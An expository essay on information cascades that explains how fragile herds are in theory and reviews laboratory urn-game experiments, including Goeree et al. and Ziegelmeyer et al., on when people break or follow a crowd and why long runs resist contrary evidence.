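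Finely divided choices lie between these cases. If players may report only whole percentages, a cascade eventually starts, but not until one colour, say red, leads by nine balls and the public odds are 512 to 1. At that point a player reports 100% whichever colour they draw. One blue ball drawn in public breaks the cascade, because the next player reports 99% after drawing another blue ball and 100% after drawing a red one. By the formal definition this cascade is as fragile as the original, yet the public ball has hardly changed what anyone thinks. It would take nine blue balls drawn in public to bring the group back to even odds. When choices are finely divided, breaking a cascade may therefore change players' actions only slightly and come nowhere near reversing them.

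An extra option can also make learning worse. If players in the original game can decline to guess and take 70% of the prize, the first player, who is 67% sure after seeing a ball, declines whatever its colour. So does everyone else, and no evidence accumulates. Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998), in *Social learning in a changing world*, noted that such safe options, which they called insurance actions, can enlarge the set of beliefs at which cascades occur. This cascade is fragile too, because if the experimenter draws one ball in public, a player who then draws the same colour is 80% sure and guesses.

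### People who follow their own signal

Some people ignore the crowd and act on their own information, like the revealers in the model by Peres and colleagues. In that model, the best share of revealers at place *t* is *c*/*t* for some constant *c*, because this share balances two kinds of error.

In a two-to-one urn, revealers err a third of the time, so the chance of error at place *t* is at least a third of their share there. Errors can therefore disappear only if revealers become rarer. The other errors come from wrong cascades that later players have not yet detected. If the share of revealers at place *t* is *c*/*t*, about *c* ln *t* of them have appeared by then, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*t* grows like the natural logarithm of *t*. A third of revealers contradict the crowd in a right cascade, compared with two thirds in a wrong one.

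Later players expect some number *m* of contradictions in a right cascade and 2*m* in a wrong one. Right and wrong cascades are equally likely at a count of about 1.44*m*, and the chance that the count falls on the misleading side of that threshold shrinks roughly like e^(−0.086*m*). Since *m* is (*c*/3) ln *t*, this chance is about *t*^(−0.0287*c*). The best value of *c* is about 34.9, where the chance falls as fast as 1/*t* and the error rate is about 11.6/*t*. If *c* is smaller, undetected wrong cascades cause most of the errors in a long line, and if it is larger, the revealers cause more errors than necessary.

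Partial self-reliance does not guarantee that a population learns the truth. Peres and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Bernardo and Welch on overconfident "entrepreneurs", who give their own signals more weight than they deserve. Wrong cascades can still persist if these people give any weight to what others did, and learning becomes certain only when they disregard everyone else. Peres and colleagues also describe a result by Acemoglu, Dahleh, Lobel and Ozdaglar for the case where people see only some of their predecessors. A population with bounded signals still learns the truth if enough of its members see too few earlier choices to outweigh their own evidence.

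Such people also make a long run of agreement count as evidence. In a game where 10% of players are revealers, nobody knows which, and indifferent players follow their own ball, a red cascade starts at public odds of 4 to 1 that the urn is red. Each further red guess is slightly more likely if the urn is red than if it is blue (a likelihood ratio of 29/28), because a revealer with a blue ball would have guessed blue. Twenty red guesses in a row provide about as much evidence as one red ball shown to everyone. After 100 in a row, the odds are about 134 to 1, and it takes seven blue balls shown in public to make an ordinary player's guess depend on their own ball again, compared with one at the start of the cascade.

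In this game, a dissenting guess is much stronger evidence than an agreeing one. A single blue guess is as informative as a blue ball drawn in public, because only a revealer would make it. With every hundred players, the odds on the crowd's choice typically triple if the herd is correct and fall to about a quarter of their previous value if it is wrong. A herd that has stayed nearly unanimous for a long time is therefore hard to break and probably right. The 1992 claim that a longer herd is no stronger holds only if everyone follows the crowd whenever the evidence favours doing so, and knows that the others do too.

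### A changing world

The urn stays fixed, but in more realistic settings the right choice can change, for example when the better restaurant loses its chef. The possibility of a change can be enough to break a cascade, as an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues shows. One hundred people choose whether to adopt something, using private signals that are right 90% of the time, and almost certainly fall into a cascade. Before the next person chooses, there is a 5% chance that the right choice has switched. The probability that behaviour then reverses is at least 9.35%, nearly twice the probability that the right choice has changed.

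A cascade among people with 90% signals is right with probability 94%. The possible switch lowers this to 89.6%, so if person 101 receives a contrary signal, they are 51% confident that the crowd is wrong and act against it. If person 102 also receives a contrary signal, a cascade starts the other way. The chance of two contrary signals is 0.896 × 0.1² + 0.104 × 0.9², which is 9.35%.

Bikhchandani and colleagues presented this as an account of fads, in which mass behaviour shifts for no visible reason. But most of the reversals in their example are improvements, since the second term in the sum, where the crowd's choice is now wrong, accounts for about nine tenths of the total. Behaviour changes more often than the right choice does mainly because doubt about whether it has changed gives people a chance to correct an old mistake.

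The example also needs accurate signals. If signals are right two times in three, as in the urn game, the same 5% chance of a switch lowers confidence in the cascade only from 71% to 69%. This still outweighs a contrary ball, so the cascade continues. At that accuracy, the chance of a switch must exceed one in nine to break the cascade. With a 5% chance, signals must be at least about 89% accurate.

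In the model by Moscarini and colleagues the state can change after every choice, with the same small probability ε each time. Every cascade then ends without any new information. Its followers reveal nothing, and meanwhile the early choices become less relevant, so the public belief drifts back towards 50%. For private signals of accuracy *p*, they showed that a cascade can last no longer than

log(1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)) / log(1 − 2ε)

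which for two-thirds accuracy is 29 people if ε is 1% and 5 people if ε is 5%. Cascades on a single action do not arise at all unless ε is below *p*(1 − *p*), or 22% in the urn game. Past that point, old choices lose their relevance too fast to outweigh anyone's own signal.

In this model, a cascade weakens as it ages. With ε at 1%, the strongest possible cascade starts with the public belief at about 79%. Breaking it at that point requires a contrary public signal that is about 66% accurate. After eight more people, 60% accuracy is enough, and after twenty, 53%. Near the end, almost any contrary public signal is enough, and soon afterwards the cascade breaks without one.

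Short cascades do not by themselves imply frequent changes of behaviour, because the next cascade may well form on the same action. *The Emergence of Fads in a Changing World* (Huang, 2022) shows that actions change more often than the state in the long run, in the same environment with the added rule that an indifferent person copies the previous one. With a signal accuracy of 80% and a 1% chance of change per period, the state switches on average once every 100 periods, while actions switch at least once every 61. The number of people in any cascade is limited, and when a cascade ends, a single contrary signal is enough to change what the next person does.

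### When people gain from agreeing

In the models so far, players care only about being right. Older theories of conformity also include sanctions and gains from making the same choice as others, which change how much evidence it takes to break a herd.

In one variant of the urn game, players also earn a bonus worth 1% of the prize for each earlier player whose guess they match. If the first player guesses red, the second now guesses red even with a blue ball, because the evidence is then tied and the bonus favours red. The cascade starts one player sooner, at public odds of only 2 to 1. A player who draws a blue ball after *n* red guesses still has evenly balanced evidence, but guessing red earns a bonus of *n*% of the prize. A contrary public signal has to outweigh that bonus, so it breaks the herd only if its accuracy exceeds (100 + *n*)/2 per cent.

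| Earlier players, all guessing red | Public accuracy needed to break the herd |
|---|---|
| 2 | 51% |
| 20 | 60% |
| 50 | 75% |
| 90 | 95% |
| 100 or more | no signal is enough |

This herd rests on less evidence than the ordinary cascade, yet after a hundred players even proof that the urn is blue would not break it. A penalty of 1% of the prize for each earlier player contradicted would have the same effect. If players instead lose 1% of the prize for each earlier player they match, a red cascade breaks by itself after 34 red guesses, because by then a player with a blue ball prefers to guess blue, the less crowded colour. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this point when choosing their examples, because information is a more plausible explanation when people agree despite a penalty for doing so.

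A run of identical guesses doesn't show whether people are following the crowd for its information or for a bonus. Letting people choose in secret would not change a purely informational herd, since each follower believes that the crowd's choice is the better bet. But a player who joins fifty others for the bonus may be 70% sure that they are wrong, and would guess differently if no one could reward or punish the guess. A small public correction should therefore work better where people follow the crowd for its evidence than where they fear the consequences of leaving it. If both motives are present, a correction may change beliefs well before it changes behaviour.

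The bonus in this example depends on guesses already made, which no announcement can change. When people instead gain from matching what others are about to do, they learn from a public signal both about the state and about what everyone else has just heard. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted that if everyone expects others to switch, each person gains by switching, so a central authority may be able to move a whole population to a new convention. They cited Kuran's argument that people become more willing to oppose a government openly once they believe it will fall. A herd of this kind can persist despite much contrary private evidence and then reverse suddenly.

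Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, gave the double role of public signals an exact form. Each person in their model chooses a number and wants it to be close both to the true state and to the average of what others choose. The person has one private signal and one public one. Let *r*, between 0 and 1, be the weight on matching others, and measure the precision of a signal by one divided by the variance of its error. If the public signal has precision α and the private signal precision β, the weight that each person gives to the public signal is

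α / (α + (1 − *r*)β)

With equally precise signals and no wish to match others, the weight on the public signal is one half, as Bayes' rule requires. It rises to two thirds when *r* is 0.5 and to 91% when *r* is 0.9. The weight rises because the public signal is a better guide than a private one to what other people will do, since they use it too, even though it is no more precise than before.

People's wish to agree with each other makes public signals powerful, whether the signals are right or wrong. Morris and Shin showed that a more precise public signal can leave people worse off on average, because they put so much weight on an error they all share. In their model, this happens only if *r*, the weight people place on matching others, exceeds one half and private signals are at least eight times as precise as the public one. Outside that range, better public information helps. The wish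 to agree also gives a correction more force when everyone knows that everyone has heard it than when each person receives it privately, even if the evidence is identical.

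## Do cascades break in the laboratory?

An experimenter who runs the urn game knows which ball every player drew, and so can see when someone follows the crowd against their own evidence. The 1992 theory predicts that a player whose contrary ball is no more accurate than anyone else's will stay with the crowd, even if the run is short. It also predicts that stronger contrary evidence, such as a public draw on top of the player's own ball or a more accurate private signal, will lead a player to leave the crowd, however long the run is. In practice, players often break short runs when they have only an ordinary ball to go on, and often stay with long runs despite having stronger evidence against them.

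Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck point out in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information* that players in the standard game can err only by following others too little, because following is the right choice whenever their ball contradicts an established run. When players hold stronger contrary evidence, they can err only by following too much. Random guessing would therefore make cascades look fragile in the first test and sturdy in the second, so a departure from the theory is more informative if it grows or shrinks in a regular way.

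Experimenters say a cascade has begun once guesses of one colour lead by enough that a perfectly rational player would ignore an ordinary ball of the other colour. They count a break whenever someone then guesses the other colour.

### Contrary balls of ordinary accuracy

In Anderson and Holt's basic game, six students guessed in turn, earning $2 for a correct answer. Players whose ball contradicted an established run of identical guesses followed the run about 70% of the time. *Fragility of information cascades* (Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues, 2010) splits those data by the length of the run. Players followed 64% of the time after two identical guesses and 80% of the time after five. In theory, the two rates should be equal, because the third player and the sixth face the same odds.

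Players in other experiments were also reluctant to go against their own ball. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Kübler and Weizsäcker in which players had to pay a small fee to see a ball. Only the first player should pay, since everyone else can copy that guess for free, but later players kept paying. Weizsäcker also pooled 13 cascade experiments and found that when going against their own ball would have paid off, given how people actually played, players did so less than half the time.

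Students might behave differently from people who watch other people's trades for a living. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, ran the game with 55 professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, who earned $4 for each correct guess, and 54 students, who earned $1. In 441 decisions, players should in theory have ignored their own ball, and they did so in 245 (56%). The rate was 61% among students and 49% among professionals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

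The professionals avoided wrong cascades better than the students did in one version of the game. One urn held six balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held five *a* and two *b*. A *b* ball was therefore much stronger evidence (a likelihood ratio of 2) than an *a* ball (6/5). In this version, about 12% of the professionals' cascade decisions were wrong, compared with 25% of the students'. Across all versions, the rate at which professionals joined wrong cascades also fell with practice, from 13% in the first three rounds to 2% in the last three.

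With these urns, one *b* ball outweighs as many as three *a* balls, so the evidence can favour the second urn even when most of the balls are *a*. In such cases, players who held a *b* followed it 74% of the time, and players who held an *a* followed it 69% of the time, though they should have ignored it. Alevy and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two rates, so the players seem to have trusted their own ball without much regard to how strong its evidence was.

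In the experiment by Cavatorta and colleagues, people decided whether to invest in a project using a private signal that was correct 70% of the time and the number of earlier players who had invested. They did not see how many had declined, and they did not know their own place in the order. A player with a bad signal should invest anyway after seeing two investments in a group of three, four in a group of ten or seven in a group of 19. Players with bad signals invested less often than they should have in these cases, which fits the older results.

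A player with a good signal should always invest in this game, even if nobody else has. If everyone held back after seeing no investments, seeing none would convey nothing, so it's no reason to ignore a good signal. Yet in the groups of ten and 19, players who saw no investments usually declined to invest. In theory almost 60% of decisions in those groups should have been investments, but at most 40% were. So people can give others' decisions too much weight as well as too little, even when no stronger evidence is available.

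### Runs among twenty and forty players

A six-player game stops soon after most cascades begin, so it cannot show how long they last. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues used sequences of 20 and 40 players. They ran the sessions at two Californian universities in 2002 and 2003. Each player drew from an urn of nine balls, and the draw indicated the correct urn with probability 5/9 or 6/9, depending on the session. A correct guess earned $1 and a wrong one 10 cents. There were no public draws or better-informed players, so the only private evidence a player could have against a cascade was a single ordinary ball, which should never be enough to break it.

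Nearly every cascade broke, and the first to form lasted until the final player in only 25 of the 322 sequences. The next table gives the share of sequences with an unbroken cascade in progress after a given number of guesses.

| Guesses made | Accuracy 5/9, 20 players | Accuracy 5/9, 40 players | Accuracy 2/3, 20 players | Accuracy 2/3, 40 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36% | 36% | 50% | 53% |
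| 10 | 15% | 14% | 31% | 42% |
| 20 | 4% | 2% | 13% | 32% |
| 40 | – | 0% | – | 13% |

In Anderson and Holt's game the figure after six guesses was 64%, not far above the 50% and 53% here. Goeree and colleagues concluded that many of the cascades in the earlier experiment went unbroken only because the game ended. The share that survives depends heavily on accuracy. In one extra session with 20 players and an accuracy of 3/4, 28 of 30 sequences ran unbroken, though all 30 came from the same group of people.

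In 84% of the breaks, the player who broke the run held a contrary ball, so the breaks were not just slips and gave later players some information. Over 75% of the guesses immediately after a break matched the guesser's own ball, so the cascade had broken in the strict sense as well. The pattern was weaker in the 40-player sequences with two-thirds accuracy, where about two thirds of the players who held a contrary ball just after a break still guessed the crowd's colour.

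To follow what happened next, Goeree and colleagues kept a running count of one colour's lead over the other. Each informative guess moves the lead by one, and a lead of two starts a cascade. Guesses that follow the cascade leave the lead at two, while a guess against it cuts the lead to one. A new cascade forms when either colour next leads by two.

| Accuracy and players | Cascades per sequence | Broken wrong cascades followed by a right one | Broken right cascades followed by a wrong one |
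|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9, 20 players | 3.5 | 23% | 7% |
| 5/9, 40 players | 7.5 | 11% | 6% |
| 2/3, 20 players | 3.0 | 31% | 9% |
| 2/3, 40 players | 3.7 | 20% | 1% |

After a break, therefore, the next cascade was usually on the same colour. But wrong cascades reversed more often than right ones in all four versions, and they were shorter on average. The final cascade in a sequence was more likely to be right than the first. Of the reversals, 63% went from wrong to right, even though there were many more right cascades than wrong ones.

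This is weaker self-correction than the paper's title might suggest. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues summarise the published article as finding that most wrong cascades, once broken, gave way to right ones. In the working version by Goeree and colleagues, only about 21% of broken wrong cascades did. Most reversals, however, were from wrong cascades to right ones.

The 21% is low compared with a simple benchmark. Suppose that after a break every player follows their own ball until one colour leads by two. With two-thirds accuracy, a right cascade would follow a broken wrong one in 8 cases out of 15 (53%), and a wrong cascade would follow a broken right one in 1 case out of 15 (7%). (The 53% is slightly below the 4/7 calculated earlier for a contrary public ball, because this count requires one more contrary guess.) The observed rates after broken right cascades are close to the benchmark, but those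 after broken wrong cascades, 20% and 31%, are far below it. Breaking a wrong cascade therefore gave people a smaller chance of reaching the right answer than the theory implies.

### Extra balls drawn in public

Anderson and Holt's second experiment is the closest to the kind of disclosure the theory describes. After the fourth guess, the experimenter drew one or two more balls for everyone to see, and the last two players then guessed using these balls and their own. The design produced few cases in which the new evidence could have ended a cascade, and Anderson and Holt did not report how often it did. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues later counted 13 situations in which a player had several draws against the cascade, and the cascade collapsed in five of them.

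Five out of 13 is 38%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 68%. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the same people played round after round, so the cases are unlikely to be independent. The result counts against a rule that a cascade always collapses when a player has several contrary draws, but it can't be used to tell whether collapse is rare or common.

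Whether a public signal should break a cascade also depends on how indifferent players choose. A player who sees one blue ball in public and draws another should leave a red cascade if indifferent players toss a coin, but faces only even odds if they always follow their own ball. In the sessions run by Goeree and colleagues, 85% of indifferent players followed their own ball, which falls between these two cases.

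At that rate, the odds on red start at about 3.3 to 1, and two blue balls make blue only 55% likely. With $2 at stake, the player gains about 19 cents on average by leaving the crowd. A player who has seen two blue balls in public and holds a third has a much better reason to leave, because blue is about 71% likely. The count of 13 does not separate these cases, and some of the eight players who stayed may have lost almost nothing on average by doing so.

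### A better-informed second line

Testing fragility properly takes many more situations in which someone ought to break a cascade. The experiment by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues produced 107 such situations, using 96 students from the University of Strasbourg. The sessions took place in the winter of 2000, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Fragility of Information Cascades* (Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, 2008). Willinger and Ziegelmeyer (1998) had already asked whether better-informed players could break a cascade, in *Are more informed agents able to shatter information cascade in the lab?*

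Each session had 16 players in two lines. The nine in the low line played an ordinary urn game in which a drawn ball indicated the right answer two-thirds of the time, and everyone could see their guesses. The seven in the high line drew from an urn in which four of the five balls indicated the right answer. The first high-line player guessed after seeing two guesses from the low line, the next after three, and so on up to eight. Nobody saw the high line's guesses. Each group played 15 rounds and learned the right answer after every round. Players earned 10 francs for a correct guess and lost 5 for a wrong one.

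The high line's guesses stayed hidden, so they could not influence the low line. Every high-line player therefore saw only guesses made by people with weaker signals, and knew this. The experimenters could compare two people who had seen exactly the same guesses and differed only in how informative their own ball was. They also replaced anyone who made a mistake on a quiz about the rules, so few players are likely to have misunderstood the task.

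The computer also chose urn A with probability 55% instead of 50%, so that no player was ever exactly indifferent between the urns. A single guess of A is then enough to start a cascade on A, while a cascade on B takes two guesses of B. The next table gives the probability that the crowd is right if every player is perfectly rational.

| Type of cascade | Before drawing a ball | After a contrary ball of 2/3 accuracy | After a contrary ball of 4/5 accuracy |
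|---|---|---|---|
| On A | 71% | 55% | 38% |
| On B | 77% | 62% | 45% |

A low-line player should always follow the cascade, and a high-line player with a contrary ball should always break it.

A high-line player's ball, with 4/5 accuracy, has a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as two ordinary balls combined. A high-line player who drew a contrary ball therefore had as much contrary evidence as an ordinary player who draws one contrary ball and sees another in public. The experiment did not include a public signal, but it tested whether people act on evidence strong enough that it should break a fragile cascade.

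In the low line, cascades formed roughly as in earlier experiments. Players whose ball contradicted the run of earlier guesses still followed the run 69% of the time overall. Only 24% did so after a single guess of A, although that one guess should have been enough to persuade them. The rate was 64% when one urn led by two guesses and 100% when it led by seven.

In the high line, only about a third of the predicted breaks occurred. The rate ranged from 20% to 53% across the six sessions and was below half in five of them. High-line players with a contrary ball broke the cascade at least half the time when one urn led by at most three guesses, but only 15% of the time after five or more identical guesses. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues concluded that cascades are not fragile, and that any fragility they have at the start soon disappears.

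Carelessness alone does not explain this. The stakes were small, since leaving a cascade on B was worth about 1.5 francs on average (20 US cents at the time) and leaving one on A about 3.6. Small stakes could make people choose almost at random, but random choice would have broken about half the cascades at every length. A rate of 15% means that players were following the crowd on purpose. In three of the sessions, the experimenters also asked players for their beliefs, and players reported more confidence as the run got longer.

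Players in the high line did slightly better by following the crowd than they would have done by following the theory. If they had always obeyed their own ball, as the theory prescribes, they would have been right in 76.19% of their 630 guesses, because that is how often the balls were right. They were actually right in 78.25%, or 13 more guesses, so failing to break long runs did them no harm overall. Players in the low line made 33 fewer correct guesses out of 810 than they would have made by following the theory.

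The conclusion about fragility has limits. The main analysis leaves out about half the histories because they included a guess that the theory rules out, though Ziegelmeyer and colleagues report similar results with all guesses included. The 107 situations came from only 42 high-line players, or about two and a half each. Because no one saw the high line's guesses, the experiment could not show what a crowd does after a better-informed player dissents. It measured whether better-informed players leave the crowd, which they must do before their choices can reverse it.

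High-line players also had to dissent alone, based on one ball that only they had seen. People might find it easier to act on the same amount of evidence if everyone had heard it, but the 13 cases from Anderson and Holt's second experiment are too few to show whether making the evidence public helps.

### Why long runs can be sturdy and still break

Goeree and colleagues found that almost every cascade broke, even when the balls people drew were only as informative as usual, whereas Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that most cascades survived contradiction by a more informative ball. These results are compatible because the first study measured whether a cascade broke at any point in a long line of people, and the second measured what one person did at a given point.

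A small chance of breaking at each step adds up over many steps. Suppose a cascade starts with the third player in a line of 40, and each of the remaining 38 players has a 5% chance of going against it. The chance that it survives them all is 0.95³⁸, or 14%. In the 40-player sequences with two-thirds accuracy, 13% of cascades ran unbroken. How fragile these cascades seem therefore depends on whether one looks at a single player or the whole line.

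The actual chance of a break falls as the run goes on. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues report that in the published data of Goeree and colleagues, it was below 10% after a dozen identical guesses when the balls' accuracy was two thirds. Most breaks therefore came early, and the few runs that lasted longer were much more stable. In both experiments, people with contrary balls were more likely to follow a long run than a short one, whether or not those balls should have changed their guess.

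This makes timing important for someone who wants to correct a wrong cascade, unlike in the 1992 theory. If the low line is wrong, a high-line player has an 80% chance of drawing a contrary ball. At the rates Ziegelmeyer and colleagues observed, such a player has at least a 40% chance of dissenting when the lead is three or less, but about a 12% chance after five or more identical guesses. One early high-line player is therefore nearly as likely to dissent as at least one of four late ones, if the four decide independently.

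None of these experiments tested a clear public correction on a crowd that had already agreed dozens of times, which is the case where the theory makes its boldest claim. Participants in the high line saw at most eight guesses, and the public draws in Anderson and Holt's game came after only four. In the runs of up to 40 guesses, the strongest new evidence was an ordinary private ball.

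## Why do long herds resist contrary evidence?

Players stay with a long run because they believe it is right. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues asked players how likely each urn was and paid them by a rule that rewards honest answers. Most of the 5,535 answers came from players who had seen others guess. Their stated beliefs kept rising after a cascade began, although in theory they should have stayed level.

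### What the players believed

Players had no trouble judging evidence that didn't involve other people. Before anyone had guessed, they put the chance of urn A at 53% on average, when the true chance was 55%. Low-line players who then drew an *a* ball put it at 66%, compared with 71% under Bayes' rule, and those who drew a *b* ball put it at 35%, compared with 38%.

Players' beliefs departed from the theory once they had guesses to interpret. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that the players' answers were close to what they would believe if everyone always announced their own ball. The table gives the theory's benchmark and this one for a high-line player whose ball, which is right four times in five, contradicts a run of A guesses.

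| Guesses of A in a row | Belief in A according to the theory | Belief in A if every guess revealed a ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 38% | 55% |
| 3 | 38% | 71% |
| 5 | 38% | 91% |

In the experiment, high-line players with a contrary ball came to favour the crowd's urn once its lead reached about three. Their guesses agreed with their stated beliefs about 97% of the time. So the low rate of breaks in long runs reflects these players' belief that the evidence favoured the crowd's urn, and a theory of the resistance has to explain that belief.

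### Counting copies as evidence

People would form such beliefs if they counted copied choices as independent evidence, an error called redundancy neglect. The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin modeled herding among people who make this error, and Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2015) later tested the model in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*. In the model's extreme form, people assume that every earlier choice reflects only the chooser's private signal.

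Suppose ten players in the urn game have all guessed red. Only the first two guesses provide evidence, and they put the public odds on red at 5 to 2. Someone who treats the ten guesses as ten red balls gets odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If this player draws a blue ball, the odds fall to 512 to 1, and a public signal for blue must be more than 512/513 (about 99.8%) accurate to make them guess blue. For a player who also draws blue but ignores the last eight guesses because they are copies, the signal only has to be more than 5/9 (about 56%) accurate.

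Much milder neglect has the same effect in a longer run. If a player gives each copied guess only a tenth of the weight of a ball, a hundred copies count as ten balls, and the odds on red reach 2,560 to 1. A public signal would need to be about 99.9% accurate to break that run, whereas a much less accurate one would be enough if players discounted the copies fully.

However, redundancy neglect can't explain why players are slow to join a run. Anyone who reads two red guesses as two red balls puts the odds at 4 to 1 on red, and still at 2 to 1 after drawing a blue ball. They should therefore follow even more willingly than the theory predicts, but low-line players often guessed against a lead of two when they drew a contrary ball.

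### Errors and limited reasoning

Another explanation begins with mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, everyone sometimes makes the wrong guess, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, and everyone allows for this when reading the guesses of others. Goeree and colleagues used a version in which a player who believes in the red urn with probability π guesses red with probability

1 / (1 + e^(λ(1 − 2π)))

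Here λ measures how strongly players respond to the payoff, with the prize for a correct guess set at 1. Players guess at random if λ is zero and almost always make the better guess if it is very large.

A player who holds a blue ball after two red guesses is nearly indifferent between guessing red and blue, so mistakes are frequent and reduce the expected payoff only slightly. With λ at 7, the formula predicts that such a player will follow the run 64% of the time, rising to 84% after five red guesses. The rates in Anderson and Holt's basic game were 64% and 80%.

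Because players with blue balls sometimes leave the herd and guess blue, each red guess is slightly more likely when the urn is red. Goeree and colleagues proved that in this model every guess moves the public belief, and that the belief eventually converges to the truth. But it moves slowly. The next table compares the public odds on red under each account. The figures in brackets show how accurate a public signal must be before a player with a blue ball favours blue.

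| Red guesses in a row | Fully rational players | Quantal response, λ = 7 | Full redundancy neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 to 1 (56%) | 2.3 to 1 (54%) | 4 to 1 (67%) |
| 5 | 2.5 to 1 (56%) | 3.2 to 1 (62%) | 32 to 1 (94%) |
| 10 | 2.5 to 1 (56%) | 4.0 to 1 (67%) | 1,024 to 1 (99.8%) |

Quantal response therefore explains why players are reluctant to follow a herd, but not why they are reluctant to leave one. At the same λ, a player whose ball is 80% accurate and contradicts a run of five should leave the run about 68% of the time. High-line players left runs of five or more 15% of the time. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found the same failure at every value of λ. In the model, later guesses add almost no information if players make few errors, and no guess is very informative if they make many.

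Overweighting one's own signal has a similar weakness as an explanation. Goeree and colleagues added it to their model by letting a player count one private ball as more than one. This explains why people hold out against a short run. It also gives later players some reason to trust a longer run, because the guesses then reveal more of the private balls. But overweighting a strong ball should make high-line players even quicker to leave the crowd, and they were slower.

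Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004) proposed a third account, in which people misjudge how others reason. Their model uses three values of λ: the player's own, the one the player attributes to others, and the one the player thinks those others attribute to their predecessors. In their experiment, where players had to pay for signals, the attributed error rates rose at each step. Players seemed to think that others were less rational than themselves, and that those others considered their predecessors even less rational.

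Ziegelmeyer and colleagues fitted this model to their data and got a different pattern in each line.

| Sensitivity to payoffs (a higher value means fewer errors) | Low line | High line |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| What the player attributes to others | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| What the player thinks others attribute to their predecessors | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Low-line players thought that others made more mistakes than they did, so they discounted the first guesses and relied on their own ball. High-line players thought that others made few mistakes, but that those people considered earlier guesses little better than noise. If that were true, those people would rely mainly on their own balls, and each guess in a run would be fresh evidence. Full redundancy neglect is the limiting case, in which a player believes that others make no errors and consider all earlier guesses worthless.

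This is the only one of these accounts that fits both the reluctance to follow and the reluctance to leave, but it does so by estimating each line separately. It improved on quantal response by 42 points of log-likelihood (a standard measure of fit) in the high line, but by only 5 in the low line. It's odd that a more informative ball would give people a higher opinion of everyone else's care. The experimenters assigned players to their places at random, so the two lines should not have differed in temperament. The estimates describe the two patterns well but don't explain why the better-informed players saw the crowd so differently.

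### Is it a mistake to stay?

In theory, a high-line player should always leave. But real players don't follow the theory, so a real run may contain more evidence than a theoretical one. In the low line, nearly every guess that departed from the theory matched the player's own ball. A run that nobody has left is therefore some evidence that few players drew contrary balls.

Low-line players with a contrary ball followed the crowd 24% of the time after a single guess of A and 64% of the time at a lead of two. At those rates, and assuming players with an agreeing ball always guessed with the crowd, three guesses of A in a row put the odds on A at about 4.3 to 1, and three guesses of B put the odds on B at about 3.8 to 1. A high-line player's contrary ball has a likelihood ratio of 4, which nearly cancels those odds, so a player who left the herd after three guesses had about an even chance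 of being right.

High-line players did slightly better than if they had always followed their own ball. When their ball was misleading, they still guessed correctly 45% of the time, and when it was right, they followed the crowd to a wrong guess 11% of the time. The balance improved along the line, reaching 72% and 12% for the last high-line players.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues concluded that high-line players learned successfully from others. But following the crowd turned about 67 wrong guesses right and about 54 right guesses wrong, and chance could easily produce a difference of 13. The data rule out a large loss from staying with the crowd but don't show a gain. They also don't show that the players' stated beliefs were accurate. A player who puts the crowd's chance of being right at 91% when it is nearer 50% may lose nothing in this game, but would still wrongly ignore somewhat stronger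 contrary evidence.

In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) had 72 players watch a line of people whose balls were right two times in three. The 72 players guessed again after each new public guess. In one part of the experiment, their own balls were more reliable, right six times in seven, a likelihood ratio of 6. March and Ziegelmeyer then used the line's actual behaviour to estimate how often the crowd's colour would have been the better guess.

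Even long runs carried only about as much evidence as two balls, or odds of roughly 4 to 1. That would exactly balance a ball that is right four-fifths of the time, as in the earlier experiment, but it is weaker than a ball that is right six-sevenths of the time. Following the crowd against the stronger ball would have been right only 26% to 41% of the time, depending on the run and the colour. Players still followed the crowd in about half of these cases once it led by four or more, which was plainly a mistake. They made the better guess 98% of the time before seeing anyone else and 92% of the time afterwards, so they would have earned more had they seen nobody.

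### When people follow too little

Most earlier work found the opposite error, that people rely too much on their own signals. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) measured the size of this error across 13 experiments. The average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, but with correct expectations they should have done so at anything above even odds.

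Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, replied that Weizsäcker's method exaggerated the bias. He had estimated the accuracy of the signals from how the draws happened to come out, although players knew the true accuracy from the rules. In four of the treatments, his estimates implied that even the first player should contradict their own signal. The method could also make sensible players look biased. When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues applied it to a model of players who make occasional errors but learn correctly, it put the share of right choices at 61% in situations where players should follow others, while the true share was 88%.

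They repeated the analysis with the known accuracies on 30,683 decisions from a slightly different set of 13 experiments. The bias shrank but did not disappear.

| | Weizsäcker | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of one's own signal being wrong at which the average player abandons it | 68% | 61% |
| Correct choices when it pays to follow others | 44% | 60% |

Players were reluctant to follow others, but this cost them fairly little. In the reply's figures, they earned 87% of what they could have earned when following others was more profitable, and 93% when following their own signal was more profitable.

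March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer (2012), in *Do We Follow Private Information when We Should?*, found both errors in the same data. Their participants lost much more by herding naively than by trusting their own signals too much. March and Ziegelmeyer classed about a third of their players as successful learners, a third as too ready to conform and a third as too attached to their own signals.

### Separating the causes

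March and Ziegelmeyer ran three further experiments to find out which step of the reasoning goes wrong. In the first, computer players announced their own balls, so participants had no copying to discount and no doubt about how the others behaved. The average participant still abandoned a strong ball when it was 1.4 times as likely to be right as wrong. Some excessive herding therefore comes from misusing probabilities, because people read too much into a short string of matching balls.

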